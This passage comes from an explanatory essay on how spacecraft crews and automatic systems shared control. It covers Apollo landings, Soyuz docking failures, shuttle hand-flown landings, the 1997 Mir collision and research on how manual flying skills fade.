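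Ragsdale replies most directly to the sceptic, writing that Apollo 11 "probably would have crashed" in P65 because the computer's position was wrong by about four miles. The error was dangerous because it had brought the lander to rough ground that nobody had chosen. It would not have caused a crash by itself, since the radar still measured height and speed. It is also unclear exactly where the computer would have landed, because fuel sloshing in the tanks made the lander rock and the angles Aldrin read out were up to two seconds old. Fjeld reports that later analysis put the computer's real target more than 500 feet from where Armstrong thought it was, nearly the width of the crater. An automatic landing might have ended among boulders, inside the crater or on usable ground.

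Eppler adds that on all six flights the commander judged the computer's first landing point unsatisfactory. The commanders may have wanted to fly, though, which weakens their judgment as evidence. NASA's robotic Surveyor craft had also landed on the Moon without a pilot to pick a spot, although Eppler thinks two were probably lost to engine trouble. But the Surveyors weren't carrying people who needed to take off again, so toppling on landing would have mattered much less.

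The Apollo landings support having a person aboard to choose the landing spot, but they leave open whether that person also had to fly the last few hundred feet. The computer could not detect boulders. Its radar measured altitude and speed, and its automatic programs would have set the lander down on a rock as readily as on flat ground. Somebody had to look for a clear spot, whether or not the commanders enjoyed flying. In principle, a commander could have seen the rocks, moved the target during P64 and let the computer do the rest. Nobody tried this all the way to the ground, so the flights do not show whether it would have worked as well as P66.

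### Control in degrees

The commander could leave the computer alone, change its target, or control the attitude and descent rate himself while the computer handled the thrust. At each stage he took on only the work he thought he could do better than the computer. On Gemini VIII, by contrast, Armstrong had to shut down the whole main thruster system to stop one thruster.

The commander was also well prepared to take over. He had been comparing the computer's aim with the view outside, so he did not have to work out the situation from scratch. On Apollo 11, Armstrong had also tried the manual controls early in the approach before returning the lander to automatic flight. Bainbridge's operator, who watches a plant for years and then has to run it without warning, has neither advantage. But the commander's preparation depended on having time to look outside, and the alarms on Apollo 11 took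 up much of that time.

Throughout the descent, Apollo crews compared the main computer's readings with those of a second guidance system. A different contractor had developed the second system separately, to reduce the chance that both would contain the same mistake. Its main purpose was to get the lander back to orbit if the main system failed, and mission rules did not allow crews to land with it. Gene Cernan, who commanded Apollo 17, later said he thought it would have been good enough near the surface, and that he would not have wanted to give up so close to landing because of a computer problem. Ragsdale, however, writes that it could not support a landing.

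Splitting control between the pilot and the computer could also be dangerous. In *LGC-Astronaut Interfaces During Landing*, a memo explaining later software to crews, Eyles warns against working the throttle by hand while the computer controlled attitude. If the pilot used more thrust than the computer's equations called for, the computer might compensate by turning the lander so that the engine pushed it towards the Moon. P66 avoided this conflict because the computer adjusted the engine to suit the pilot's commands.

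A commander who took over also could not fully reverse the decision. In the later software, he could switch between the manual and automatic versions of P66 as often as he wanted, but he could not return to P64 and have the computer fly him to a chosen spot. Near the surface, the crew also lost the option to abort. If the descent engine failed higher up, they could drop the lower half of the lander and fire a separate engine to climb away, but this took time while they were still falling. Eppler gives the minimum safe height as 80 feet plus 10 feet for every foot per second of descent. At 2 feet per second, a crew below 100 feet was too low to escape this way and had to land.

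## Why did manual control sometimes fail when cosmonauts needed it?

An Apollo commander took over from a computer that he had been checking throughout the descent. Soviet cosmonauts of the same period usually had to take over because the automatic system had already failed, and for several of them, having manual controls on board was not enough. Some could not reach the controls from their seats. Others had to wait for permission, had no instrument showing how fast they were approaching another spacecraft, or had trained on a simulator that did not match what they saw.

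Most of these cases involved Soyuz, the spacecraft that Korolev's bureau designed after Vostok to meet and dock with other craft in orbit. *Rockets and People* (Chertok, 2011) gives the fullest account from the designers' side. Boris Chertok was a deputy chief designer responsible for control systems and led some of the accident investigations, so he was partly judging his own department's work, though he blames it quite often.

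### Controls out of reach

Voskhod 2, which carried Pavel Belyayev and Alexei Leonov into orbit in March 1965, was a Vostok rebuilt for a larger crew, with couches in place of the single ejection seat. Drew Ex Machina's *The Mission of Voskhod 2* (2015) says engineers turned the couches 90 degrees from the old seat's position but left the control panel and optical sight where they were. Gerovitch says they moved the panel and sight to the left. Either way, the commander could not work the manual controls while strapped into his seat.

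Before reentry, the automatic system that pointed the spacecraft failed. According to Gerovitch, an error in its mathematical model made it treat working thrusters as faulty and shut them down. AmericaSpace's *To Swim in Space* (2014) attributes the failure to a Sun sensor, probably damaged by gas from the explosive charges that jettisoned the airlock. The retrorocket would not fire unless the spacecraft was pointing the right way, so ground controllers told the crew to turn the spacecraft manually.

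Belyayev took off his helmet, because he could not bend his neck in it, and lay across both seats to reach the controls. Leonov crawled under his own seat and held Belyayev by the torso to keep him from floating up and blocking the sight. They had to climb back into their seats before firing the retrorocket, because their weight affected the spacecraft's balance. Getting back and checking the direction one last time took most of a minute. A spacecraft in low orbit covers nearly eight kilometres every second, and they landed well past their target, in thick forest. They spent two nights in the snow before rescuers reached them.

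The crew had permission to take over and the skill to do it from a very awkward position, but the manual controls barely worked. Chertok recounts that before the flight Belyayev asked Korolev whether he could try the manual controls in orbit, and Korolev refused. Gerovitch thinks the layout of the controls came from engineers treating the cosmonaut and the automatic system as two separate ways of flying the spacecraft. They put their effort into making the automatic system reliable. An emergency that required manual control seemed unlikely, so when they needed room for new equipment, they took it from the manual controls.

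The commission that investigated the flight criticised both the design, for making it impossible to fly from the seats, and the crew, for breaking the rules. It dropped both criticisms from its final report, one in exchange for the other.

On Soyuz 1, in April 1967, Vladimir Komarov could point his spacecraft for its return by hand but could not release its parachute manually. The Space Review reports that about ten days before launch, engineers listed at least 101 anomalies in his spacecraft and a second one meant to join it. Equipment failures in orbit forced controllers to end the mission early. Komarov pointed the spacecraft for its return with a method that he and the ground team worked out during the flight. Gagarin, who had spoken to him by radio, demanded to know what the control engineers would have done without a person aboard. Then the automatic parachute release failed, and Komarov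 had no manual way to override it. He died when the capsule hit the ground, though a manual release might not have saved him.

### Docking in the dark

Soyuz did not carry a crew again until October 1968, when Georgy Beregovoy, an experienced test pilot, flew Soyuz 3 alone. He was to dock with an uncrewed Soyuz on his first orbit. An automatic radio system called Igla, which measured the distance between the two craft and their relative speed, would bring him within about 200 metres, and he would steer the rest of the way.

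Planners had chosen a launch time that suited the landing, which put the docking on the night side of the Earth. Beregovoy would have to judge the other craft's position from four lights on it. The upper two shone steadily, the lower two blinked, and together they formed a trapezoid. He had to steer until they formed a straight line. Mark Gallay, a test pilot who advised the designers, warned that this was too much to ask of a man who had just become weightless for the first time. He wanted Beregovoy to have a day in orbit first. The designers replied that they did not have the fuel or supplies for an extra day.

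The automatic system, Igla, worked well and brought the spacecraft close together. Beregovoy then took over. He could see the lights but did not realise that the two craft were almost upside down relative to each other. He used more than 40 kilograms of propellant in two minutes, compared with about 30 for the whole automatic approach, and had too little left to try again.

The engineers saw this as a clear case of human error. General Kamanin, who was responsible for the cosmonauts' training, pointed out that the controls on board differed from those in the simulator. Beregovoy said the real controls moved the spacecraft at the slightest touch. He had also practised correcting only small errors in roll, and the simulator did not show the other craft's main antenna, which would have helped him see which way up that craft was. He admitted some carelessness too, because he had knocked the control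 stick while reaching for a camera and set the spacecraft spinning. Chertok mostly blames the planners, himself included, for making a person the "decisive yet least reliable link" in a task that automatic systems had already done twice.

After this failure, Soviet leaders preferred automatic docking. AmericaSpace's *‘For the Tenth Time’* (2014) describes Kamanin telling the next crews, on Christmas Eve 1968, that the leadership "recommended" it, and the cosmonauts arguing against it. Vasily Mishin, who had succeeded Korolev as chief designer, unexpectedly sided with the cosmonauts. He now needed to prove that his bureau's manual controls were usable, and he resisted pressure from his own minister.

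In January 1969, Vladimir Shatalov docked Soyuz 4 with Soyuz 5 by hand. He had practised far more on the simulator than later crews would, had spent a day getting used to weightlessness, and made the final approach in daylight.

### Waiting for permission

In October 1969, Shatalov could not repeat his success. He commanded Soyuz 8, which was to dock with Soyuz 7, but Igla failed when the two were about 1,000 metres apart. The crew asked the ground for permission to approach by hand, and while they waited the spacecraft drifted to about 3,000 metres, too far for a manual approach.

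The next day, controllers brought the two craft close enough for the crews to see each other. Shatalov now had permission, but he had no instrument to measure the distance to Soyuz 7 or how fast it was changing, and he kept losing sight of it as he manoeuvred. Every attempt failed. The comparison with January is unusually clear because he was still the same skilled pilot, but lacked the authority to act in time on the first day and the information to act well on the second.

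According to Gerovitch, officials nevertheless held the cosmonauts responsible. Chertok writes that there was "nothing to blame the cosmonauts for", because his engineers had not given them the instruments they needed. The failure led engineers to develop a separate device for measuring distance and speed, which a crew could use if Igla broke down.

### Cold reserve

Soyuz 15 set off for the Salyut 3 space station in August 1974 with Gennady Sarafanov and Lev Demin aboard. When they were 350 metres away, the automatic docking system, Igla, measured the distance as 20 kilometres and fired the engine to reach a speed suited to that distance. The spacecraft rushed towards the station at 72 kilometres per hour. By luck, the program for an approach from 20 kilometres included some sideways motion, which carried Soyuz past the station with 40 metres to spare. Igla tried again and made another dangerous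 pass. By the time the crew proposed docking by hand, they had so little propellant left that ground control refused.

Gerovitch describes this crew as being in "cold reserve". They watched the automatic system passively but were expected to take over at once if it failed. Unlike an Apollo commander, they had to start by doubting their main source of information. At 72 kilometres per hour, a spacecraft covers 350 metres in less than 18 seconds. In that time Sarafanov and Demin would have had to notice that the reading was wrong, work out that the engine was speeding them up instead of slowing them down, and shut the system off.

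Engineers argued afterwards that the crew should have recognised the malfunction from the instruments and the view outside, and stopped the system. Those responsible for training replied that this failure was not on the list they prepared crews for. The engineers' criticism is more reasonable for the later pass than for the first, since by then the crew had seen the system go wrong. But the crew still had no rehearsed procedure, and Chertok says they did not know what was happening.

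Politics also affected the verdict. A Soyuz was due to dock with an American Apollo within a year, and NASA had asked for an explanation of the accident. Soviet officials preferred to blame the cosmonauts rather than the docking system. They reprimanded both men, and neither flew in space again.

The engineers made changes that suggest they knew the problem went beyond two people's inattention. They set up a group of specialists on the ground to prepare for failures during approach and advise the flight director in real time. They also had pilots steer the last 200 to 300 metres, so that taking over became a normal part of the flight instead of a sudden emergency.

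Under this arrangement, Igla still controlled the longer part of the approach. In October 1976, its readings fluctuated badly as Soyuz 23 approached a station, and the crew were too far away to steer by hand. Ground controllers called off the docking. This time the minister punished a designer, Armen Mnatsakanyan, whose institute had built Igla and who had told a ministry meeting that continuing to use it was "tantamount to death".

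### The port that looked like the wrong side

The crew of Soyuz 25, Vladimir Kovalyonok and Valery Ryumin, tested the new division of work in October 1977. Igla brought them to within 100 metres of the Salyut 6 station, where they switched it off and took over as planned. About one metre from the docking port, they saw what looked like the underside of the station and turned away.

They had in fact been facing the port. Their spacecraft was tilted by two degrees, within the four-degree limit for safe docking. But the simulator had reproduced the station's appearance accurately only up to one degree, so they had never seen the port from this angle. Their further attempts all failed and used so much fuel that they could not back away. Soyuz stayed dangerously close to the station for several orbits until air resistance separated the two.

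Kovalyonok and Ryumin had the authority to dock, working controls, a clear view and plenty of recent practice, but they had practised with a picture that did not match what they saw in flight. Repetition had taught them to recognise a correct approach by its exact appearance, so a harmless difference looked like a serious mistake. Gerovitch traces the error to the simulator, but the crew shared the blame and received the Order of Lenin instead of the usual, more prestigious title of Hero of the Soviet Union.

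After the pilots' mistake, mission planners decided never again to send up a crew with no experienced member. They also made automatic docking the standard mode and allowed cosmonauts to take over only if it failed. This reversed a decision made three years earlier, when a fault in the automatic system had led them to give pilots the final approach. The new rule left the simulator uncorrected and gave crews less practice at docking in flight. Ponomareva shares Bainbridge's worry about people who only monitor, and adds that practice on the ground is no substitute for controlling a real spacecraft. Cosmonauts still had to steer by hand at times, and in 1997 a cosmonaut guiding a cargo ship by remote control crashed it into the Mir station.

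Manual docking could still work well as a backup. When Soyuz T-6 approached a station in June 1982, its new onboard computer shut down automatic control at about 800 metres. The computer had treated a normal turn as a fault because its programmers had used wrong figures, passed on by a colleague over the telephone, for how the spacecraft's mass was distributed. The commander, Vladimir Dzhanibekov, switched to manual control without hesitation. The crew had trained for a manual approach from as far as 1,500 metres, and they docked on time.

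The next year, the crew of Soyuz T-8 had to attempt a manual approach from about three kilometres because Igla's antenna had jammed. They waited 30 minutes for permission from the ground, and with a quicker answer they would probably have arrived in daylight. Instead, both craft entered the Earth's shadow when they were about 200 metres apart, and the crew had to dive underneath the station to avoid a collision. They did not have enough propellant for another attempt.

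### The designers' case

Despite these failures, the designers had good reasons to prefer automation. If a spacecraft can dock by itself, engineers can test it for faults without risking a crew. After Komarov's death, they flew five uncrewed Soyuz craft under the name Kosmos before they let Beregovoy fly. Ponomareva writes that none of the early test dockings was fully successful, but Chertok identifies two pairs of these craft that docked automatically, in October 1967 and April 1968. Designers also expected automation to shorten training, let them choose from a wider range of people, and reduce the harm from human error.

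Soyuz had a further reason to dock automatically. Its designers first intended it for a lunar ship to be assembled in orbit. Ponomareva notes that the plan required five dockings, four of them by uncrewed spacecraft. Those four would have needed an automatic system however much the designers trusted pilots.

Feoktistov, the Vostok designer who later flew in space, thought that carrying someone only to steer was "an unjustifiable luxury". He wanted controls so simple that scientists could use them with little training and spend their time on research. Chertok believed that an engineer could fly a spacecraft as well as a pilot could, because events in orbit unfold slowly and leave time to think. Much of a flight does allow that time, but Soyuz 15's first pass did not.

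Chertok considered automatic docking a strength of the Soviet programme and was proud that his colleagues had not copied Apollo's reliance on astronauts. Later flights gave him good reason to be, as uncrewed Progress ships regularly delivered cargo to Soviet stations. Kamanin thought the attempt to make Soyuz fully automatic had put the country two or three years behind the United States. Both men had a stake in the argument, because Chertok's engineers built the automatic systems and Kamanin trained the pilots.

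Both could be right, because an automatic system can be a good long-term investment and still be too unreliable in its first years for anyone to neglect the backup. Shatalov (1986), in *Human Being and Computer*, takes a position between them. He had docked by hand and seen Igla fail in the same year, and he concluded that a computer could do most of what a cosmonaut did. He still wanted manual control because it made a spacecraft more reliable and gave its crew more confidence.

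### The paradox of disciplined initiative

The cosmonauts' training manual left the most important decisions to Mission Control, yet designers expected crews to cope with emergencies that no instructions covered. Gerovitch calls this need to be both obedient and inventive the "paradox of disciplined initiative". He thinks a person may fail by not recognising when to break the rules, unlike a machine, which fails when it does not follow them.

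His main example is Leonov's spacewalk from Voskhod 2, the first in history, which took place before the trouble with reentry. When Leonov tried to return to the airlock, his suit had ballooned so much that his hands and feet no longer reached the ends of it, and he could not get in. The rules required him to report any emergency and wait for instructions. He said nothing, because he did not want to alarm the ground and thought only he could solve the problem. He used a switch on the suit to let out much of its air pressure, which allowed him to move properly again. Then he climbed into the airlock headfirst, which the procedure also forbade.

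Leonov acted without asking for permission. Gerovitch suggests he may have feared that officials might hesitate to take responsibility and reply too slowly while his oxygen ran down. The delay that ruined Soyuz 8's first docking attempt four years later makes that fear look reasonable.

One man's survival after breaking the rules doesn't prove much. If he had lost consciousness after lowering the pressure, investigators would probably have cited his silence as the cause. His discipline may also have helped him. He had rehearsed the spacewalk more than 150 times, and someone who knew the suit less well might not have thought of the switch or dared to use it. Kovalyonok and Ryumin had also rehearsed extensively, but their training led them to reject a good approach. Repetition seems to have helped by teaching cosmonauts how the equipment behaved, but to have done harm when it led them to expect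 one particular picture.

Officials did not make it easy for crews to judge when to depart from instructions. They blamed Shatalov's crew, who had waited for permission, and later Sarafanov and Demin, who had not stepped in.

Ponomareva believed a cosmonaut needed curiosity, "inner freedom" and the ability to break rules. She was a qualified engineer and pilot with excellent test results, and she trained for the first flight by a woman. The selectors chose someone else, and she never flew. Gerovitch thinks her independence of mind probably counted against her.

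## Why did shuttle pilots land by hand when an automatic landing system existed?

After 1977, Soviet planners let cosmonauts dock by hand only if the automatic system failed. NASA made nearly the opposite choice for landing the space shuttle, the winged, reusable spacecraft flown from 1981 to 2011. The shuttle's computers could steer it down to the runway, but the commander took the controls for every landing. Hand flying was therefore part of the nominal mode, the way an operation is meant to run when nothing fails, and NASA had to keep its pilots ready for it.

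### A glider with one attempt

The shuttle came down without engine power, so a commander who misjudged the approach could not climb away and try again. NASA's *Approach, Landing and Rollout Flight Procedures Handbook* (2005) describes the path. From 10,000 feet the shuttle descended at an angle of 18 or 20 degrees, depending on its weight, compared with about 3 degrees for an airliner. It flew at 300 knots and dropped about 185 feet per second. At 2,000 feet the commander began raising the nose to flatten the path, which slowed the descent to about 12 feet per second. Between 80 and 30 feet the commander raised it again for the final flare, aiming to touch down at about 3 feet per second. The last 500 feet of descent took about 23 seconds.

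The shuttle was also awkward to fly. When the commander pulled back on the stick, the shuttle first sank a little, and its path took between 1 and 2.5 seconds to change. From his seat, he could barely feel the nose moving. A pilot who saw no result might pull too hard, then push forward to correct, so that the shuttle swung up and down with each correction. Bainbridge's out-of-practice plant operator overcorrects in the same way. The shuttle's software guarded against these swings by weakening the stick's effect if a pilot moved it back and forth more than about once a second. NASA trained pilots to make small, gentle movements, especially near the ground.

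### What "by hand" meant

As in the Apollo lander, the commander's stick sent signals to the computers, which moved the control surfaces to turn the shuttle. The computers usually also controlled the speedbrake, a rudder that split open to create drag. They set it at 3,000 feet based on the wind, the air density, and the shuttle's weight and speed, then corrected the setting at 500 feet.

They also gave the commander steering advice. A transparent display in front of the window showed a diamond, and he steered to keep it inside a small aircraft symbol. Smithsonian magazine's *The Astronaut Question* compares this to an airline pilot following the signals of an instrument landing system. In a hand-flown landing, the diamond disappeared at the final flare. The commander had to judge the last few dozen feet himself while the pilot, who was second in command, read out heights and speeds.

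According to *Space Shuttle autoland design*, in automatic mode the landing system controlled the shuttle's pitch, bank and speedbrake from 10,000 feet until the main wheels touched the runway. Its designers chose a path much like the one a pilot would fly, so that the pilot could take over more safely partway down.

The crew still had to lower the wheels. The pilot pressed one button at 2,000 feet to arm them and another at about 300 feet to lower them, when the commander called for it. Lowering them 100 feet too early shortened the glide by about 250 feet because of the added drag. A crew member also had to put out the probes that measured airspeed. The computers could have done these jobs, but NASA had not connected the controls to them, so a shuttle with nobody fit to press the buttons could not land safely. By 2006 NASA had prepared a kit to make the connections, in case it had to bring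 back a damaged shuttle without its crew.

### The late takeover on STS-3

NASA tried out the automatic system on the early flights. On STS-2, the second shuttle flight, the shuttle was dangerously low and slow, and the system corrected this enough for the commander to land. On STS-3, in March 1982, Jack Lousma and Gordon Fullerton left the system on for much longer.

Fullerton, the flight's pilot, later told a class at MIT that the programme was pushing to have the shuttle land automatically instead of leaving the job to the crew. He and Lousma watched the computer fly the final turn and the steep descent. As planned, Lousma took the stick only for the end of the landing. Sources disagree about the height at which he took over. A lesson written for NASA's records in 1992 by David Pennington of the Kennedy Space Center, reprinted in SpaceRef's *NASA Lessons Learned* (2003), puts it at 125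 feet. AmericaSpace's *Not a Good Place* (2022) gives 500 feet. Even from 500 feet, he would have had less than half a minute to learn how the shuttle responded.

Pennington writes that Lousma had trouble getting "into the loop". The wheels locked into place only a couple of seconds before the shuttle hit the runway. It was descending at 5.7 feet per second, which made this the hardest touchdown in NASA's records up to STS-89 in 1998.

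NASA's handbook suggests that STS-3 was already flying too fast when Lousma took over from the automatic system, although Pennington's account says the shuttle was on the right path and had the right energy. A shuttle on a normal approach slowed to 270 knots at about 200 feet. STS-3 did not slow to that speed until 87 feet, so it was already too fast if Lousma took over at 125 feet. The crew were also using speed as their cue for lowering the wheels, which is why the wheels came down so late. NASA switched to a height cue after the flight.

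On the runway, Lousma thought the nose was dropping too quickly and pulled back to slow it, and it reared up again. Engineers then discovered that the shuttle responded differently once its main wheels were on the ground, which nobody had considered, and NASA changed the software. NASA later had the computer do most of the work of lowering the nose, because measurements showed that pilots who did it by hand put more stress on the wheels. The commander started the movement with a small switch on the stick, and the software controlled how fast the nose came down.

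Fullerton blamed the landing on the plan, which he called "dumb when you look back, really dumb", and not on Lousma. Afterwards, commanders took over when the shuttle slowed below the speed of sound, roughly five minutes before it stopped. That happened at 40,000 feet by his account and at about 50,000 according to the handbook. This gave them time to get a feel for the shuttle while they were still high enough to correct a mistake.

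One rough landing is limited evidence for a rule that NASA kept for nearly three decades. Fullerton was defending a friend, and the crew had other disadvantages. The first two crews had priority in the simulators, and when the STS-3 crew crashed in the simulator, often nobody could tell them whether it or their flying was at fault. Still, Fullerton's explanation is convincing because the shuttle took up to 2.5 seconds to respond to a command, so a pilot who took over near the ground had time for only a few corrections.

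### Two ways to avoid a late takeover

Pennington instead concluded from the same flight that NASA should test the automatic system through touchdown to a full stop. He thought certifying it would greatly reduce risk. He and Fullerton agreed that a pilot should not have to take over in the last seconds, but Fullerton wanted the pilot to be flying already, while Pennington wanted the automatic system to be able to finish the landing. STS-3 doesn't show which solution is better, because Lousma's trouble began at the handover and both solutions remove that handover.

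Pennington was mainly concerned about longer flights. In the early 1990s NASA was extending the time a shuttle could stay in orbit, and he wanted a way to bring it back if the crew could not help at all. Even a healthy crew would be landing just as their bodies readjusted to gravity. According to NASA's handbook, this can make accelerations feel stronger and slow a person's thinking. Those effects could lead a pilot to overcorrect, which was dangerous in the shuttle.

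NASA kept the automatic system for emergencies, which would not have stopped commanders from landing by hand on ordinary flights. NASA's rules in 2005 listed the equipment that had to be working before a crew could rely on the system all the way to touchdown. But a crew who used it would have been the first to find out whether it worked, when they were least able to correct it.

The system was difficult to test with people aboard. If it failed during the last few seconds of a test, the commander would have to take over when doing so was most dangerous, as Lousma had done.

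The Soviet Union avoided this problem by flying its own shuttle, Buran, without a crew, whereas NASA had put two people on its shuttle's first trip to orbit. In November 1988 Buran orbited the Earth twice and landed automatically on a runway at the Baikonur launch site, which proved that a large winged spacecraft could return from orbit and land by itself. Buran never flew again, so nobody learned how reliably it could do this.

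NASA would have had to keep training its commanders to land even with a certified automatic system. *Space Shuttle GN&C Development History and Evolution*, a history by Zimpfer, Hattis and other engineers who worked on the shuttle's guidance and control, attributes this to the backup computer. Four main computers ran the same software, so one programming mistake could disable all of them. A fifth ran software that a separate team had written, but the crew could only fly the shuttle by hand when using it. Like Bainbridge's operator, commanders who relied on automatic landing would therefore have had to land by hand in one of the worst emergencies without having done so on ordinary flights.

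The landing record gives some support to NASA's choice. Up to STS-89, commanders usually landed gently, descending at an average of 2 feet per second at touchdown, about the rate the automatic system was designed to achieve. There were no automatic touchdowns for comparison. The average also combines short and long flights, and it doesn't show whether commanders did worse after two weeks in orbit or a longer break from practice.

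### What it took to keep pilots ready

A shuttle commander landed only once per flight, often with years between flights, so nearly all landing practice had to happen outside the shuttle. NASA's most realistic training was in the Shuttle Training Aircraft, a Gulfstream II business jet modified to descend like the shuttle. ESA's *STS 121 Commander Steven Lindsey seated in the cockpit* (2006) explains that the aircraft reproduced the shuttle's cockpit, movement, view and handling from about 35,000 feet down.

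A business jet glides far too well to imitate the shuttle's descent. NASA added flaps that reduced its lift and modified the thrust reversers, which normally slow a jet on the runway, to work in flight. *NASA's Shuttle Training Aircraft*, a page from the private aviation company Flexjet, says the aircraft could descend at up to 12,000 feet per minute. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that pulling out of a normal practice approach subjected the crew to 1.8 times the force of gravity. Some people at NASA doubted that a business jet could withstand hours of this flying, and the agency seriously considered a Navy attack aircraft instead. NASA eventually operated four of the Gulfstreams, and every shuttle crew trained in them.

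Astronauts made roughly 500 practice approaches before first flying as a shuttle pilot and roughly 1,000 before first flying as commander, according to Flexjet. AOPA says only that every pilot made "hundreds". Commanders and pilots also had to fly the T-38, a small supersonic jet, for 15 hours a month, according to *T-38s soar as spaceflight trainers* (2011). Mission specialists, who did not sit at the shuttle's controls, had to fly the T-38 for four hours a month.

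Approaches in the training aircraft ended just above the runway, so pilots could not practice lowering the nose, the part of the STS-3 landing that had surprised everyone. Crews also could not practice in the aircraft once they were in orbit. Richard Searfoss, the pilot of the two-week flight STS-58, considered shuttle landings extremely difficult even in the best conditions. Before launch in October 1993, he told reporters he was concerned about the effects of weightlessness and about going a couple of weeks without practice, the Roanoke Times reported.

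His flight carried a possible remedy, a landing simulator called the Portable In-Flight Landing Operations Trainer (PILOT). Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center had designed it in less than a year for about $500,000. Searfoss, commander John Blaha and flight engineer William McArthur practised on it in orbit and were to judge its value after the real landing. NASA planned five more test flights to find out how well it worked for training (NASA, 1993).

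Astronauts were still using PILOT more than 15 years later. A NASA photograph on Google Arts & Culture (2009) shows Scott Altman practising with it in the commander's seat of the shuttle Atlantis three days before he landed the shuttle. The caption describes PILOT as a laptop computer with a joystick. Its long use suggests that crews found it worthwhile, though a comparison of landings with and without it would be stronger evidence. PILOT could refresh a commander's memory of the approach and the timing of each step, but it could not reproduce the return of gravity, which he would feel for the first time in days while flying the real shuttle.

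## What happens to a crew's skill when it is seldom used?

Shuttle pilots came home after about two weeks at most, but space station crews stay in orbit for months. In *The Effects of Automation on Work in Space*, Wickman (1989) expected station astronauts to use their piloting skills only once every three to six months, on the trip between Earth and the station, unless an emergency sent them home early. Wickman still considered piloting a critical skill. A crew aboard the Russian station Mir badly needed that skill in June 1997.

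### The collision with Mir

Progress cargo ships normally docked with Mir automatically, using a radar system called Kurs. Cosmonauts inside Mir could also fly them by remote control with a backup system, TORU, using two hand controllers like those in a Soyuz. A radio link carried the commands to the cargo ship's thrusters, and a camera on the ship showed the operator its view of Mir. According to *Collision in Space* (Ellis, 2000), a human factors analysis of the accident, crews had previously taken over within 200 metres of the station. Under the flight rules, they had to give up a docking if Kurs failed more than a kilometre away.

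NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* explains that Russia could no longer afford the rising price of Kurs, the automatic docking system, which came from Ukraine. Russian controllers wanted to find out whether TORU, the manual remote-control system, could handle more of the approach. On 4 March 1997 they had Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliev, take over a Progress cargo ship from eight kilometres away, but no picture appeared on his screen. He and his crewmates looked for the ship through the windows, and he steered it past the station. They guessed that it missed by 30 to 200 metres.

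Controllers thought the Kurs radar might have interfered with the picture, so they switched it off when they repeated the test with Progress M-34 on 25 June. This time Tsibliev had a picture but no readings of distance or speed. He took over at six kilometres, with the ship approaching at about 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5. The crew had a hand-held laser rangefinder but could not see the ship through a window when they needed to use it. Tsibliev had to judge the ship's speed from how quickly Mir grew on his screen.

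This is difficult because an object's apparent size changes very slowly when it is far away. If the ship approached at a steady 6.5 metres per second, Mir would take almost eight minutes to double in apparent size between six kilometres and three, but less than 40 seconds between 500 metres and 250. The station was also hard to make out against the clouds below it. Ellis estimates that even with a good view, Tsibliev could not have noticed a change in speed smaller than about 5 percent.

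Controllers had also told Tsibliev to save fuel for a later inspection of Mir, which gave him a reason to brake sparingly. He realised the ship was approaching too fast when it was about 250 metres away, a minute before impact. He braked continuously and tried to steer it below the station, but it hit the solar panels and hull of the Spektr module at about three metres per second.

Air began to leak out, and the crew had about 28 minutes before they would have to abandon Mir. The flight engineer, Alexander Lazutkin, had seen where the ship hit, so they knew to seal the Spektr module. He and the American astronaut Michael Foale cleared the cables from its hatch, cutting some, and the crew closed it about 11 minutes after the collision. Losing Spektr's solar panels left Mir with about half its power, according to SpaceNews' *A frightening moment in the history of manned spaceflight occurred*.

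### How much did practice matter?

Tsibliev had last trained on the TORU simulator just before his launch, four months before the collision. In *Risk of Performance Errors Due to Training Deficiencies*, a review of evidence for NASA, Barshi counts this gap among the causes. Ellis, whom Barshi cites, writes only that Tsibliev "may not have received" enough recent practice for that particular approach, and does not try to rank the causes.

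Tsibliev had kept some of his docking skills. He had a reputation as one of the best TORU operators. He had also docked his own Soyuz with Mir by hand when he arrived that year (Johannes, Bronnikov and colleagues, 2021, *Operator's Reliability During Spacecraft Docking Training on Board Mir and ISS*). But he had little recent practice at flying a long approach aimed at a point behind the station, and he had to do it without distance readings.

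Energia, the company that ran Mir, blamed the commander, Tsibliev. Its spokesman at a NASA review that September was Valery Ryumin, one of the two cosmonauts who had turned away from a good docking port on Soyuz 25. In *Valery Ryumin's comments at the STS-86 FRR* (Cowing, 1997), he said that Tsibliev had braked too late, had not stopped the ship's sideways motion, and had continued the approach at 400 metres when he should have put safety first. But Ryumin admitted that Tsibliev's good results in ground simulations had given the planners false confidence. The planners had also agreed to leave the flight engineer out of the operation.

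If those simulations were realistic, Tsibliev could do the task when freshly trained but not four months later. His skill might have faded, or he might have been exhausted. In those four months he had two days of rest, and the crew dealt with a fire, coolant leaks and power cuts. If the simulations were too easy, he might never have had the skill the test required.

After the accident, other cosmonauts tried a similar approach in a simulator on the ground. Some missed the docking target and others hit the station. The only one who braked successfully did so partly by ignoring the instructions. This suggests that the task was too hard even for people with access to a simulator, although James van Laak of NASA told Ellis that the ship was harder to control in many of these simulations than in reality.

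The missing distance readings and the decision to repeat a test that had nearly caused a collision explain more of the accident than the four months without training. More recent practice might have led Tsibliev to give up sooner, but a working speed reading would have shown him that the ship was moving too fast as soon as he took over, about 16 minutes before impact.

### Which skills fade

Experiments can separate loss of skill from fatigue and poor equipment better than an accident can. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months, and tested them again. The trainees had kept their hand-eye skills surprisingly well, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

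Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether the same skills were weak in pilots who still flew regularly but relied on automation. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 hours' experience, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows a pilot how to steer turned off. Even so, the group flew fairly well by hand. While approaching the airport area on basic instruments, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses, seven of 48 assigned speeds and five of 48 assigned altitudes.

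The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Nearly all could still operate the older radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what to do next. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it. Only one of the 16 completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that identify faulty instruments. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots slowed down enough to set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times. The pilots were good at noticing a fault but often had trouble deciding which instrument to trust or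 what to do.

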